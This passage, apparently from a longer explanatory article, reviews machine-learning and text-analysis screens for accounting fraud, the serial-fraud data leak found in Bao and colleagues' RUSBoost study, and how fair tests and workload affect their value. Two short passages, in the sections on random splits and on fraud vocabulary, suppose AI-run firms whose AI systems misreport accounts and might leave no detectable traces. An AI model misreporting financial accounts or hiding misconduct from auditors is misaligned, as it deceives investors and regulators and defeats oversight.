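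Versions of the method differ in small ways. The formulas in *Prediction* leave out the ½, which doubles every vote but doesn't change the rankings. Its program also draws the frauds with replacement, so a tree may train on some frauds twice and others not at all. The trees don't have to be very small, since the best setting in the chapter's trials used 300 trees with up to 15 levels of questions.

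The same chapter offers some evidence that undersampling improves fraud detection. It compares three methods on the 28 items, testing each on the years 2003 to 2008. The average AUC was 0.646 for logistic regression, 0.666 for boosting without undersampling, and 0.705 for RUSBoost. The chapter doesn't test whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce, but RUSBoost beat plain boosting in five of the six years.

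### The two rivals

Bao and colleagues compared RUSBoost with two existing approaches. The first was a logistic regression on 14 ratios, similar to the F-score. It predicts the logarithm of the odds of fraud from a weighted sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₄x₁₄

Here p is the probability of fraud, each x is a ratio and each β is its weight. A given increase in one ratio multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor, whatever the other ratios are. In an 11-ratio version in the draft by Bao and colleagues, a company that had issued stock or debt during the year had about 3.8 times the odds of fraud of an otherwise identical company that hadn't. A rise in unpaid bills equal to 8% of assets, roughly what Halden had in its year of rapid growth, multiplied the odds by only 1.15.

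The second rival was a support vector machine, which Cecchini, Aytug and colleagues used in *Detecting Management Fraud in Public Companies* (2010). This method treats each company as a point in space and looks for the boundary that separates frauds from non-frauds with the widest margin. A mathematical function called a kernel lets it draw the boundary using new quantities computed from the original data. Cecchini and colleagues designed a "financial kernel" that uses ratios as the new quantities.

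For every pair of raw items, the financial kernel covers six ratios across two consecutive years. Suppose Halden's unpaid bills rose from $80,000 to $160,000 while its sales rose from $800,000 to $1,000,000. The six ratios for this pair are:

- unpaid bills divided by sales in the first year (0.10), and the inverse (10)
- unpaid bills divided by sales in the second year (0.16), and the inverse (6.25)
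- the first year's ratio divided by the second's (0.625), and the inverse (1.6)

The last figure shows that unpaid bills grew 60% relative to sales. The 24 raw items form 276 pairs, which yield 1,656 ratios. The method combines elements of the other two, since it starts from raw items and uses ratios, as accountants do, but lets the algorithm choose them. Unlike RUSBoost, it also uses year-to-year changes.

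Cecchini and colleagues' original results were strong, but Bao and colleagues found two ways in which the test had used information from the future. Cecchini and colleagues had tuned their model on the same companies that they tested it on. They had also tested it only on known frauds and on honest companies from the same industry and year, and a regulator can't choose companies that way without already knowing where the frauds are. Frauds made up 3.35% of such a matched sample for 2003 to 2005, compared with 0.67% of all companies. In the draft, the model's AUC was 0.80 on the matched sample and 0.74 on all companies with both problems fixed.

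Small matched samples were normal in this field. Jofre and Gerlach list 19 earlier studies, with samples of between 30 and 620 observations. In about half of the studies, frauds made up half the sample. Some report accuracy above 90%, but that is weak evidence of how well a screen would work when it has to search thousands of companies for a few dozen frauds.

### Training on the past

Bao and colleagues used data on US public companies from 1991 to 2008. They did not go back further because a model trained on frauds from the 1980s might have learned patterns that no longer applied. Around 1990, according to their draft, Congress gave the SEC new powers to fine wrongdoers and bar them from running public companies, and the agency's enforcement became more punitive. Stock options also became a much larger part of executives' pay in the 1990s. The share of fraud cases involving understated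 expenses or debts rose from 18% to 31% between the two decades.

For the first test, the researchers trained RUSBoost on data from 1991 to 2001 and used it to rank the companies of 2003. They then added 2002 to the training data and ranked the companies of 2004, continuing this way through 2008. Before testing, they chose the number of trees by training models with 100 to 3,000 trees on data from 1991 to 1999 and comparing their AUCs on 2001 data.

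The researchers skipped one year between training and testing, so that the last training year's results were two years old when the test year's results came out. Earlier research had found that frauds take about two years, on average, to become public. Without the gap, the model would learn from frauds that nobody had yet discovered when the test year's results came out.

Two years may be too short, because the earlier research measured the time until someone first disclosed the fraud, while the labels come from AAERs, which take longer. *Prediction* finds a median of 3.7 years between the end of the last misstated year and the release. It also finds that, as of September 2002, about half of the 1997 firm-years that the SEC eventually identified as fraudulent had no AAER yet. The share was 83% for 1999 and 90% for 2000. Real users of a screen would therefore have to train it on recent data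 in which most of the frauds are labeled honest.

A second precaution concerned frauds that last several years. The typical case in the data lasts two years, and a tenth last four or more. If a company misreported from 2001 to 2003, a flexible model could learn to recognise that company in training and then identify it in the test. That would raise the model's score without showing that it could find new frauds. Bao and colleagues say they changed the training labels of such companies from fraud to non-fraud. The drawback is that the model trains on some known frauds as if they were honest.

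### The published scores

These are the researchers' published average results for 2003 to 2008, taken from their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary. The next section covers what Walker and others found when they re-examined them.

| Model | Inputs | AUC | NDCG, top 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 14 ratios | 0.672 | 0.028 |
| Support vector machine with financial kernel | 28 raw items | 0.626 | 0.020 |
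| RUSBoost | 28 raw items | 0.725 | 0.049 |

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is a measure that search engine developers use. Only frauds in the top 1% of the list earn points, and higher-ranked frauds earn more. A fraud in first place earns 1 point, one in third place earns 0.5 and one in sixtieth place earns about 0.17. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

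RUSBoost scored best on both measures, but its score for the top of the list, 0.049, was far closer to zero than to a perfect score. According to Walker, 4.5% of the firm-years in RUSBoost's top 1% were known frauds, compared with 2.63% for the logistic regression. RUSBoost's rate is several times the 0.7% in the whole dataset, but it amounts to 16 correct flags in six years, with eight in 2003 and none in 2008.

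With so few hits, luck could account for some of the lead. The number under each rival's score in the summary appears to be a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. For AUC, it is 0.012 for the support vector machine but 0.167 for the logistic regression. Neither NDCG gap is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

The scores had been far higher in the Bao and colleagues draft of 2015, which tested only 2003 to 2005:

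| | AUC in the draft | AUC as published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on 14 ratios | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| Support vector machine | 0.740 | 0.626 |
| RUSBoost | about 0.82 | 0.725 |

In the draft, up to 18.6% of RUSBoost's top 1% were known frauds, four times the published figure. The AUC of the two flexible models fell by about 0.1 between the draft and the published version, while that of the simple regression did not fall. This pattern would be expected if the flexible models had been recognising companies from their training data in the draft, which describes no step for handling frauds that span the training and test periods. But the researchers also changed the test years, the set of items and the list of AAERs, so these serial frauds may explain only part of the drop.

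### What the trees relied on

A model made of hundreds of decision trees is hard to interpret, but researchers can measure how much each item helps the trees separate frauds from non-frauds. In the draft by Bao and colleagues, the five most important items were cash, total assets, shares outstanding, the share price, and property, plant and equipment. Sales ranked only seventeenth, although companies misstated revenue more often than any other account.

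The researchers found it reassuring that the top ten items overlapped with the accounts that the SEC had found misstated, such as inventories and receivables. That interpretation seems generous, because the importance scores barely differed, from 0.009 for the top item to 0.008 for the tenth, so the ranking is weak evidence of which items mattered. Some overlap was also inevitable, because one of the misstated categories was "assets".

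The SEC does not list shares outstanding or the share price among the misstated accounts. The researchers suggest that the number of shares helps because misstating companies often issue stock, and that the price helps because insiders and others trade on what they know. They leave both ideas for others to test. Another possibility is that several of the top items simply measure company size. An investigator would want to know which explanation is right, because an unusual number of shares alone gives little indication of what to investigate.

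### Adding auditors, boards and markets

Bao and colleagues used only financial data because they are cheap to obtain for any public company and allow a direct comparison with older models. In *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2021) applied gradient-boosted trees to accounting figures combined with data on audits, corporate governance and the stock market.

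Gradient boosting also builds trees one after another, but it corrects mistakes differently from RUSBoost. In simplified form, it starts by giving every company the same probability of misstatement, say 1%. A company that misstated its accounts then has an error of 0.99, and any other company has an error of −0.01. The algorithm then builds a tree to predict these errors. Suppose the tree groups together 50 companies, five of which misstated their accounts. Their average error is 0.09, so the algorithm raises their probability by a fraction of that amount. If the fraction is one tenth, the probability rises from 1% to 1.9%. The next tree is built to predict the errors that remain. Small steps make the model less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data.

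The main finding of Bertomeu and colleagues was that accounting variables did not detect misstatements well on their own, but became important in combination with audit and market variables. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 400 companies divide evenly into four groups:

| | Volatile share price | Stable share price | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large accruals | 9 of 100 misstated | 1 of 100 misstated | 5% |
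| Small accruals | 5 of 100 misstated | 4 of 100 misstated | 4.5% |

Taken alone, accruals make little difference to the rate of misstatement, which is 5% in one group and 4.5% in the other. But among companies with volatile share prices, the rate is nearly twice as high when accruals are large. Among companies with stable share prices, large accruals are associated with a lower rate, perhaps because these companies have long contracts with reliable customers. A decision tree can represent this pattern by splitting companies first by share price volatility and then by accruals. A regression that gives each variable one fixed weight can represent it only if someone adds the combination as a separate variable.

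This finding also bears on the Accounting Quality Model. Lewis's warning signs included friction with the auditor, but in a plain regression a change of auditor adds the same amount to predicted accruals at every company. If Bertomeu and colleagues are right, the SEC could have chosen useful variables and still missed some of the information in them.

The two teams used different data and different sets of misstatements, so their scores can't show whether their model is better than RUSBoost. The extra data also limit coverage, because a screen that relies on auditor and market data can't assess a company that has no outside auditor or traded shares.

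### Forecasting misstatements

All these models look for misstatements in accounts that a company has already published. *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning* (Parker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tries to forecast misstatements one and two years ahead. It applies extreme gradient boosting, a fast version of the method described above, to raw financial data, audit variables and qualitative features. The researchers update the model as new information arrives. They report that it beat the benchmarks over both periods in predictive power and economic impact.

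According to Frost (2026), in an article for the University of Texas at San Antonio, the model learned to detect material misstatements, which include honest errors as well as deliberate ones, from more than 59,000 observations between 2001 and 2014. Including honest errors gives the algorithm more cases to learn from, but a company it flags may have made careless bookkeeping mistakes rather than committed fraud, so the result is more useful to an auditor than to a prosecutor.

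Frost lists the variables that predicted most:

- how long the auditor had worked for the company
- comprehensive income, which adds to net income some gains and losses that the income statement leaves out
- whether the company was foreign
- accrued interest and penalties
- how the company's payments to its auditor for other services ranked against those of other companies
- how much its stock returns varied

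Only two of the six variables, comprehensive income and the interest and penalties, are accounting figures, and neither is among the 28 items that Bao and colleagues used. The interest and penalties relate to tax benefits that the company has claimed but might lose if the authorities challenge them. A large amount suggests aggressive tax accounting, which is similar to Lewis's idea that a wide gap between book and taxable profit is a warning sign. Two of the other four variables concern the auditor. Together with the finding of Bertomeu and colleagues, these six variables suggest that the 28 raw items omit much useful information.

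Parker and colleagues identified these variables with explainable AI, a set of methods for measuring how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. These methods can partly address Bauguess's complaint that machine learning gives investigators no particular act to look into. A reviewer could at least learn that a company's score came mostly from its tax penalties, and start by examining those.

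Forecasting misstatements is plausible in principle, since Dechow and colleagues found that accruals were already high before the first misstated year. If it worked, it would be more useful than detection, because an auditor or regulator could step in before investors lost money. Parker and colleagues ran simulations in which investors did better with forecasts than with models that detect existing misstatements. Parker and colleagues also argue that regulators could use the forecasts to decide which companies to inspect.

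Misstatements often last two years or more, so a model can predict next year's by detecting one already under way. Forecasting is hardest for companies whose accounts are still clean. The data are also old. If a model's training data end in 2014, they include no examples of how companies have misreported since.

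## How accurate are these models when the test is fair?

A fair test gives a model only the information an investigator would have had at the time and has it rank every company, not a selected few. Bao and colleagues designed their test of RUSBoost to meet both conditions, but a flaw in their data gave the model some information about which companies in the test had committed fraud. Once the flaw was corrected, RUSBoost no longer outperformed the other models on the highest-ranked companies, where investigators would look.

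### How a model can recognise a company

Researchers call a fraud that lasts several years a serial fraud. Suppose Halden invents customers in 2000, 2001 and 2002, and the SEC publishes its AAER in 2005. A researcher later tests how well a model would have ranked companies on their 2002 accounts. With a two-year gap, the training data end with the accounts for 2000. Halden's rows, with invented figures, look like this:

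| Accounts for | Shares outstanding | Property and equipment | Label | Role in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 2.00 million | $400,000 | 1 | training |
| 2001 | 2.00 million | $410,000 | 1 | none, because it falls in the gap |
| 2002 | 2.02 million | $420,000 | 1 | the answer the model has to guess |

Boosting keeps raising the weight of the cases that earlier trees got wrong, so a later tree may learn a rule that fits only Halden, such as classifying a company as a fraud if it has between 1.9 and 2.1 million shares and between $380,000 and $430,000 of property. This rule also flags Halden's 2002 accounts, because a company's share count and property change little in two years. That counts as a correct detection in the test, but the rule has nothing to do with invented customers and would miss the same fraud at any other company. A logistic regression gains less from such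 repeat cases, because it has one weight for each ratio and can't single out a narrow range of values.

Nobody could have trained that model at the time, either. When Halden published its 2002 accounts in early 2003, the AAER was still two years away, so an analyst's data would have had Halden labeled 0 (not fraud) for 2000. The same seems to be true of every serial fraud. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, compared the AAERs' release dates with the years affected and found none released before the last affected year.

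As a remedy, Bao and colleagues described changing Halden's training label for 2000 from 1 to 0, which is the label an analyst would have had.

### Seventeen cases with two identifiers

To make this change, the researchers' program used case identifiers to match training rows with test rows from the same fraud. Walker noticed that the dataset had two columns of identifiers. One contained the SEC's own release number. The other, which the program used, contained the same number with an extra 1 or 2 at the end. In 17 of the 413 cases, the last digit switched from 1 to 2 partway through the fraud, so the program treated each of these cases as two frauds and left the earlier labels at 1.

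The researchers switched identifiers after a gap in the data. If the database had no figure for Halden's debt issuance in 2001, they dropped the 2001 row and gave the 2002 row a new identifier. But the test doesn't use the 2001 row, and the model can still recognise Halden without it. When Walker asked about the switch, Bin Ke replied for the authors that they counted a case as a serial fraud only if its years were consecutive in the sample, a condition the article had not mentioned.

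One of the 17 cases was Delphi Corporation, whose AAER covered 2000 to 2004. Delphi had one identifier in the training years and a different one in the test years. According to Walker, RUSBoost would not have flagged Delphi for 2003 or 2004 if the identifiers had matched.

The 17 cases made up only 4% of the total but accounted for ten of RUSBoost's 16 hits, meaning known frauds in the top 1% of the list. Walker restored the SEC's release numbers, changed nothing else and ran the authors' program again:

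| Test year | Hits as published | Hits with release numbers restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | 8 | 4 |
| 2004 | 4 | 3 |
| 2005 | 2 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 9 |
| Precision in the top 1% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Walker concluded that the older logistic regression, with a precision of 2.63%, outperformed RUSBoost. Calling it a tie would be fairer, because the original article reported nine hits for the logistic regression too.

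### The reply and the erratum

Bao, Ke and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch* with *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"* (2021). They wrote that they had found no evidence that the treatment of serial fraud affected their paper's conclusions. They objected that Walker had changed the training data without choosing the number of trees again. They also pointed to other test periods, and argued that some frauds come to light well before the AAER, so an analyst might have known the earlier labels.

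The authors' own new figures undercut most of this. Walker (2021) noted in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* that retuning the model had raised the number of hits only from nine to ten. RUSBoost now scored below the logistic regression on NDCG, which measures how well a model ranks frauds within the top 1%. Extending the test to 2014 added three hits for each model. On frauds that come to light early, Gow points out that a missing figure in a commercial database does not indicate that a fraud has just become public.

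In September 2022 the authors published an erratum in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, where the original article had appeared. These are the scores for 2003 to 2008, as Gow reports them:

| | RUSBoost, published | RUSBoost, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.723 | about 0.67 |
| NDCG, top 1% | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| Hits in the top 1% | 16 | 10 | 8 |

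Bao and colleagues conceded in their erratum that an error had left about 10% of the relevant serial fraud cases unchanged, "which in turn helped model performance". They now tell users of their dataset to handle serial fraud with the SEC's release number. They did not concede that RUSBoost had lost its advantage, and emphasized its AUC, which barely changed, and the years 2003 to 2005, for which it still had the best NDCG.

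In the critique and rejoinder, Walker disputes the results at the top of the list but not the AUC. RUSBoost's lead in AUC survived the correction, but it wasn't statistically significant even before then. Its two extra hits in six years could easily be luck, and according to Gow, Walker later argued that the corrected count should be eight, the same as for the logistic regression. The emphasis on 2003 to 2005 is also weak evidence, because the main test period in the 2020 article was 2003 to 2008. Researchers who pick the best years after seeing the results are no longer testing the model on unseen data.

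The two sides never agreed on what kind of mistake this was. The authors called it a coding error. Walker and Gow both replied that the program worked as written and that the problem was in the identifiers. Gow reproduced the relabeling almost exactly with about 14 lines of code and found it hard to imagine anyone doing it by accident, especially since the authors had defended it in 2021. Gow suggested that the journal retract the article and publish a corrected version. Gow also suspected that problems like this are common in published papers, and credited the journal's rule on sharing data and code with exposing this one.

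Walker asked the journal to investigate possible misconduct. In June 2023 the journal sent Walker an unpublished report, which Klein (2023) describes in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*. The report quoted two reviewers, who both thought misconduct had not been definitively established. The senior editors agreed and closed the case. Klein complains that the report did not examine how the error came about, but does not allege misconduct. Klein is the chief editor of *Econ Journal Watch*, which published Walker's articles, and so is not a neutral observer.

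### Labels that nobody had yet

Correcting the identifiers doesn't make the test completely fair, because the correction covers only frauds that continue into the test year. If Halden's fraud had ended in 2000 and the AAER had still come out in 2005, the model would train on a label that no analyst had in 2003.

The textbook chapter *Prediction* demonstrates a simpler rule that labels a firm-year as fraud only if the SEC had released the AAER by the date of the imagined forecast. Serial fraud then needs no special step, because the SEC releases an AAER only after the last year it covers.

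Zavitsanos, Spyropoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Financial misstatement detection*, measured how much difference such dates make. They labeled 32,443 annual reports from 1998 to 2008 twice, once with AAERs and once with a database of restatements, which are corrected accounts that a company files to replace faulty ones. About 1% of the reports were misstated under either set of labels. The researchers trained models on three years of reports, tested them on the next year's reports, then moved both periods forward a year and repeated the process. The models used Bao and colleagues' 28 items with 14 ratios, the text of Management's Discussion and Analysis, or both.

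Their measure, R-precision, is the share of misstated reports among the model's top-ranked reports, counting only as many reports as there are known misstatements. If a year has 40 misstated reports and four of them are among the model's top 40, R-precision is 10%.

At first the researchers used every label, as if each misstatement became known immediately. The models that used text did much better than those that used figures. But the researchers suspected that the text models were recognising companies, since a company's reports repeat its name and its products' names every year. A model they trained only on company names did almost as well as the models trained on the full text.

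Next they used the restatement dates to change the training label from 1 to 0 for any company that had not yet corrected its accounts by the test year. This removed almost 40% of the misstatements from the training data, with the most recent years losing the most. For the 2003 test, the models could learn from about 80% of the misstatements in the 2000 accounts, 70% of those in 2001 and only half of those in 2002. The text models lost their advantage, and every combination of model and input now had similarly low scores.

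Leaving a two-year gap, as Bao and colleagues did, made the results worse. The gap removes the years with the most wrong labels, but those years also most resemble the test year. The researchers suggest that patterns of misstatement change over time, though they say this needs more study.

This study doesn't show how much RUSBoost's accuracy would fall, because the researchers tested only support vector machines and logistic regressions. They also had dates only for restatements. Many restatements correct honest errors, which are probably harder to detect than fraud. The finding about company names is harder to discount, because a company's name contains no accounting information.

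### Random splits and balanced samples

According to Zavitsanos and colleagues, most earlier studies split firm-years into training and test data at random rather than in chronological order. Suppose 80% of rows go into training and Halden's 2002 accounts end up in the test data. There is then a 96% chance that the training data include its accounts for 2000, 2001 or both. With a random split, the model has therefore already seen almost every serial fraudster it is tested on. It can also learn from later years, for instance by training on frauds from 2007 before being tested on frauds from 2001.

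A test of a fraud screen for AI-run firms would have to guard against a wider version of this leak. Firms run by copies of the same AI system may have accounts as similar as one company's accounts from consecutive years. If a researcher put some of these firms in the training data and others in the test data, the screen could appear to detect misconduct when it was only recognizing the AI system.

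Balanced samples also overstate a model's precision, the share of flagged companies that are frauds. In a doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, Walker (2021) warns that results from samples with equal numbers of frauds and non-frauds can mislead when the real ratio is about 1 to 200. In a sample with 100 of each, a model that flags 80% of frauds and 5% of honest companies would flag 80 frauds and five honest companies, for a precision of 94%. With the same 100 frauds among 20,000 honest companies, it would flag 80 frauds and 1,000 honest companies, and its precision would be 7%.

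These problems make it hard to interpret the most positive replication from abroad. In *Predicting accounting fraud using imbalanced ensemble learning classifiers*, Rahman and Zhu (2023) applied the raw-item approach to 33,544 firm-years of Chinese listed companies from 1998 to 2017. The four boosting methods they tested did far better than logistic regression. RUSBoost and a similar method that also undersamples honest companies beat ordinary boosting on average. This is some evidence that the approach works outside the United States and under a different regulator. The sample is also much larger than those in two earlier Chinese studies listed by Zavitsanos and colleagues, which had 202 and 148 companies.

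However, Rahman and Zhu used a sliding window, which moves the training and test periods forward through time, only in a supplementary test. Their main test may therefore have mixed years between the training and test data. If it did, serial frauds could explain part of the lead, because a flexible model gains more than a regression from recognising companies.

More recent models can score very high for a different reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *VERA-8B*, trained a language model to find audit risks in SEC filings and report an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases found, and 100% is perfect. Liu and Chen avoided one of the traps by keeping all of a company's filings on the same side of the train-test split. But they sampled their comparison filings and left out companies with known links to enforcement, so the test doesn't resemble a search through all filers.

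They also labeled a filing as risky only if it contained a passage supporting the label, such as a statement that the company's internal controls were ineffective. If Halden invented a customer and disclosed nothing suspicious, the correct answer in this test would be to abstain, even if the SEC later brought a case. The score therefore measures how well the model finds problems a company has disclosed. Finding those is useful to an auditor but much easier than finding hidden fraud.

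### Sixty companies to open

These scores are easier to understand as a workload. Suppose 6,000 companies file accounts, 60 of them are frauds, and SEC staff have time to examine 60 companies. If staff chose at random, 1% of their choices would be frauds, so on average they would find less than one. A screen that does five times better than chance has a precision of 5%, so its list of 60 would contain three frauds and 57 false alarms. Staff would miss the other 57 frauds.

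The results for the top 1% of Bao and colleagues' data are no better than this:

| Screen | Precision | Frauds in a list of 60 | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example | 5% | 3 | 57 |
| RUSBoost, as published | 4.5% | 2.7 | 57.3 |
| Logistic regression, as published | 2.6% | 1.6 | 58.4 |
| RUSBoost, Walker's correction | 2.5% | 1.5 | 58.5 |

Known frauds make up about 0.7% of firm-years in the real data, a lower share than in the example, so a precision of 2.5% is still between three and four times better than chance. Results also vary widely from year to year. After Walker's correction, staff who checked RUSBoost's top 60 would have found four frauds in 2003 but none in 2006 or 2008.

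The share of frauds missed is about as high as in the example. Zavitsanos and colleagues used Bao and colleagues' AAER labels for a subset of the same companies, which alone contains 189 fraudulent firm-years from 2003 to 2008. The ten hits in the erratum are therefore at most about 5% of the known frauds. Some of the false alarms may be frauds that nobody caught, but there is no way to count them from these data.

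### How a weak list can have a good AUC

An AUC of 0.72 seems hard to reconcile with a list that is 95% false alarms or worse. But a model can have both if it places most frauds in the upper half of the ranking without getting many to the very top. Here is one way that the 60 frauds in the example could be spread:

| Rank | Companies | Frauds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 60 | 60 | 3 |
| 61 to 600 | 540 | 15 |
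| 601 to 1,800 | 1,200 | 21 |
| 1,801 to 3,000 | 1,200 | 12 |
| 3,001 to 6,000 | 3,000 | 9 |

If the frauds are spread evenly within each band, the AUC is about 0.73. Most of that comes from the 48 frauds ranked between 61 and 3,000. Each ranks above thousands of honest companies, which raises the AUC but doesn't help staff who review only the top 60.

A large change at the top of the ranking barely affects the AUC. Suppose a leak in the data moves six frauds from around rank 300 into the top 60. Staff then find nine frauds instead of three, but each of the six has passed only a few hundred of the 5,940 honest companies, so the AUC rises by less than 0.005. This is why correcting the identifiers could halve RUSBoost's NDCG and leave its AUC almost unchanged.

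### When the list is worth having

Whether a list with 57 false alarms is worth checking depends on how long each company takes to check. If a first look takes two working days, staff would spend 120 days on the list and find three frauds, or 40 days per fraud. They would need 80 days per fraud at a precision of 2.5%, and 200 with a random list. Any of these might be a good use of time if catching a fraud early saves investors millions of dollars. But if each company required a full investigation of 500 days, the false alarms alone would take 28,500 days, which no agency could justify.

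Reviewing the list is worthwhile if the precision multiplied by the benefit of catching a fraud is greater than the cost of one review. Catching a fraud therefore has to be worth more than 20 times the cost of a review if precision is 5%, and more than 40 times if it is 2.5%.

A quick second check can make a weak screen much more useful. In the table above, the top 600 companies include 18 of the 60 frauds. Suppose a quick reading of the footnotes clears nine out of ten honest companies but wrongly clears a third of the frauds. That leaves 12 frauds and about 58 honest companies, a precision of 17%. Staff would open inquiries into slightly more companies than before and find four times as many frauds. The gain depends on the second check using information that the screen doesn't have, since otherwise it would tend to make the same mistakes.

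The screen also has to outperform simpler methods. Walker's dissertation compares a newer boosting method, trained on a large set of ratios and other financial variables, with older models. The F-score of Dechow and colleagues still performed well. Among the companies ranked as most suspicious, simply sorting by sales growth did about as well as the complicated methods. Since an agency can get much of what these models offer from that simple ranking, a new model has to justify its cost by the extra frauds it finds.

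Some professionals think even a good screen isn't worth using. Walker quotes Carson Block, an investor who bets against companies he suspects of fraud, complaining that screens produce "a lot of false positives". Howard Schilit, who wrote a popular book on accounting tricks, told Walker that he didn't use advanced statistical models. Investors like Block also need to know when a fraud will come out, which these models don't predict. *Prediction* cites Matt Earl, who announced a bet against the German payments company Wirecard in November 2015, when its shares cost €46.50. Earl was right about the fraud, but the shares had reached €227.72 by August 2018, and the authorities took no enforcement action until June 2020. A regulator with the same suspicion in 2015 could have opened an investigation itself.

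## What do text analysis and language models add?

A weak numerical screen becomes more useful when paired with a second check that uses information the screen lacks, such as the text of the 10-K. The SEC began by counting words. In *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (2017), Scott Bauguess, then the agency's acting chief economist, described an early test that staff ran after the financial crisis. They counted how often companies had mentioned credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. Three banks mentioned them in 1998 and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004, but the big increase came only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Even if the increase had come earlier, it would have helped only someone who already knew to count that phrase.

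### From words to topic shares

A topic model finds themes in filings without a list of phrases to look for. The usual method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), ignores word order and assumes that every filing is a mixture of a fixed number of topics. Each topic is a set of weights that give the probability of each word in text on that topic. The algorithm starts with a rough guess at the topics and estimates how much of each one every filing contains. It then adjusts the weights to fit the filings better, and repeats. Words that tend to appear in the same filings end up with high weights in the same topic. The algorithm doesn't name the topics, so a person has to read each topic's most typical words and sentences and choose a label.

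Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020), in *What Are You Saying?*, applied LDA to 131,528 annual reports from 1994 to 2012. They found 31 topics in the reports of 1994 to 1998, used them to measure the reports of 1999, then moved everything forward a year and started again. To measure a report, they multiplied the number of times each word appeared by the word's weight in a topic, and added up the results. Here is a tiny invented version for Halden, with two topics and three words:

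| Word | Weight in growth topic | Weight in borrowing topic | Times in Halden's report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| increased | 0.06 | 0.01 | 40 |
| revenue | 0.04 | 0.01 | 50 |
| loan | 0 | 0.05 | 20 |

The growth topic scores 2.4 + 2.0 + 0 = 4.4 and the borrowing topic scores 0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.9. Dividing each by the total of 6.3 gives topic shares of about 70% and 30%. Brown and colleagues then adjusted the shares for industry. If repair companies normally devote 55% of their reports to growth, the adjusted figure for Halden is the 15 points above that norm.

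The topics are only moderately clear to people. The researchers showed 180 online workers three words from one topic and one from another, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The workers were right 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### What misreporting companies write less about

Craig Lewis, who had announced the Accounting Quality Model, used topics to study how companies write while misreporting. In *Do fraudulent firms produce abnormal disclosure?*, Hoberg and Lewis (2017) compared Management's Discussion and Analysis at companies charged in AAERs with the same section at similar companies. The charged companies gave fewer details about the sources of their results, wrote more about the positive aspects of those results, and wrote less about the management team.

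A draft with the same title, Hoberg and Lewis (2015), reports that companies that inflated their revenue wrote more than their peers about revenue growth. Those that manipulated expenses wrote more about growth in research spending, which investors tend to like. Charged companies also wrote less about whether they might run short of cash.

Halden could report that "revenue grew 25% to a record $1 million", or that revenue grew by $200,000, of which $150,000 came from a hospital contract that began in March. An outsider can check the contract, so managers who had invented a customer would have a reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

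The draft also tests whether wording can pick out misreporting companies. Hoberg and Lewis took the word frequencies of each charged company from 1997 to 2001 and subtracted the average for companies of similar industry, size and age. They averaged these differences to get a "fraud vocabulary" and scored every other filing by its similarity to that vocabulary. From 2002 to 2008, 2.2% of the filings in the top tenth came from companies in a year covered by an AAER, compared with 0.7% in the bottom tenth. The rate was about three times as high, but nearly 98% of the top tenth had no known fraud. The test was also somewhat generous, because many of the frauds used to build the vocabulary were not yet known in 2002.

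Following the same companies over time gives stronger evidence that the wording relates to fraud. Their average score was near zero three years before the fraud, more than doubled when the fraud began, and fell towards zero afterwards. Hoberg and Lewis scored each company using a vocabulary built without that company's text, so the pattern can't come from matching a company's words to themselves.

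The draft also suggests a motive. When mutual funds had to sell a company's shares for reasons unrelated to the company, its text became more similar to the fraud vocabulary, and AAERs became more common. This fits the idea that some managers misreport to raise money more cheaply. The vocabulary may therefore be specific to human managers under financial pressure. An AI system that drafts an AI-run firm's annual report might leave different traces, or none.

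### Do topics add anything to the numbers?

Brown and colleagues tested this directly. Their financial model used 17 variables, mostly from the F-score of Dechow and colleagues. They tried to predict AAERs, restatements that appeared to involve intentional misreporting, and amended annual reports that mentioned fraud or an investigation. These are the AUCs for later years than the ones the models trained on:

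| Inputs | AAERs | Restatements | Amended reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial variables | 0.708 | 0.597 | 0.589 |
| Topics | 0.680 | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| Financial variables and topics | 0.742 | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Financial variables and style | 0.719 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| Financial variables, style and topics | 0.752 | 0.635 | 0.670 |

"Style" covers 20 measures such as sentence length, readability and tone. Topics alone did about as well as financial variables, and the two together did better than either alone. When the model already had financial variables and style, topics still added about 0.03 for AAERs and restatements but almost nothing for amended reports.

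The paper's headline figure is a larger gain, of up to 59%, in detecting high-risk AAER cases when topics were added to financial variables and style. This gain is relative, so a list that had caught 10 frauds would catch about 16. The equivalent gain was 50% for restatements but only 6% for amended reports.

Hindsight may inflate these results, as it may with the numerical models. Brown and colleagues had no release dates for AAERs, so they assumed that all frauds in the training years were already public. They did have dates for restatements and amended reports, and they removed any fraud label that nobody could have known at the time. Topics improved on financial variables by about as much in these stricter tests, which suggests that hindsight doesn't explain the gain.

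Zavitsanos and colleagues, by contrast, found that text lost its advantage once they dated the labels properly. The results may differ because their models used individual words, including company names, while a regression on 31 topic shares has little capacity to memorise specific companies.

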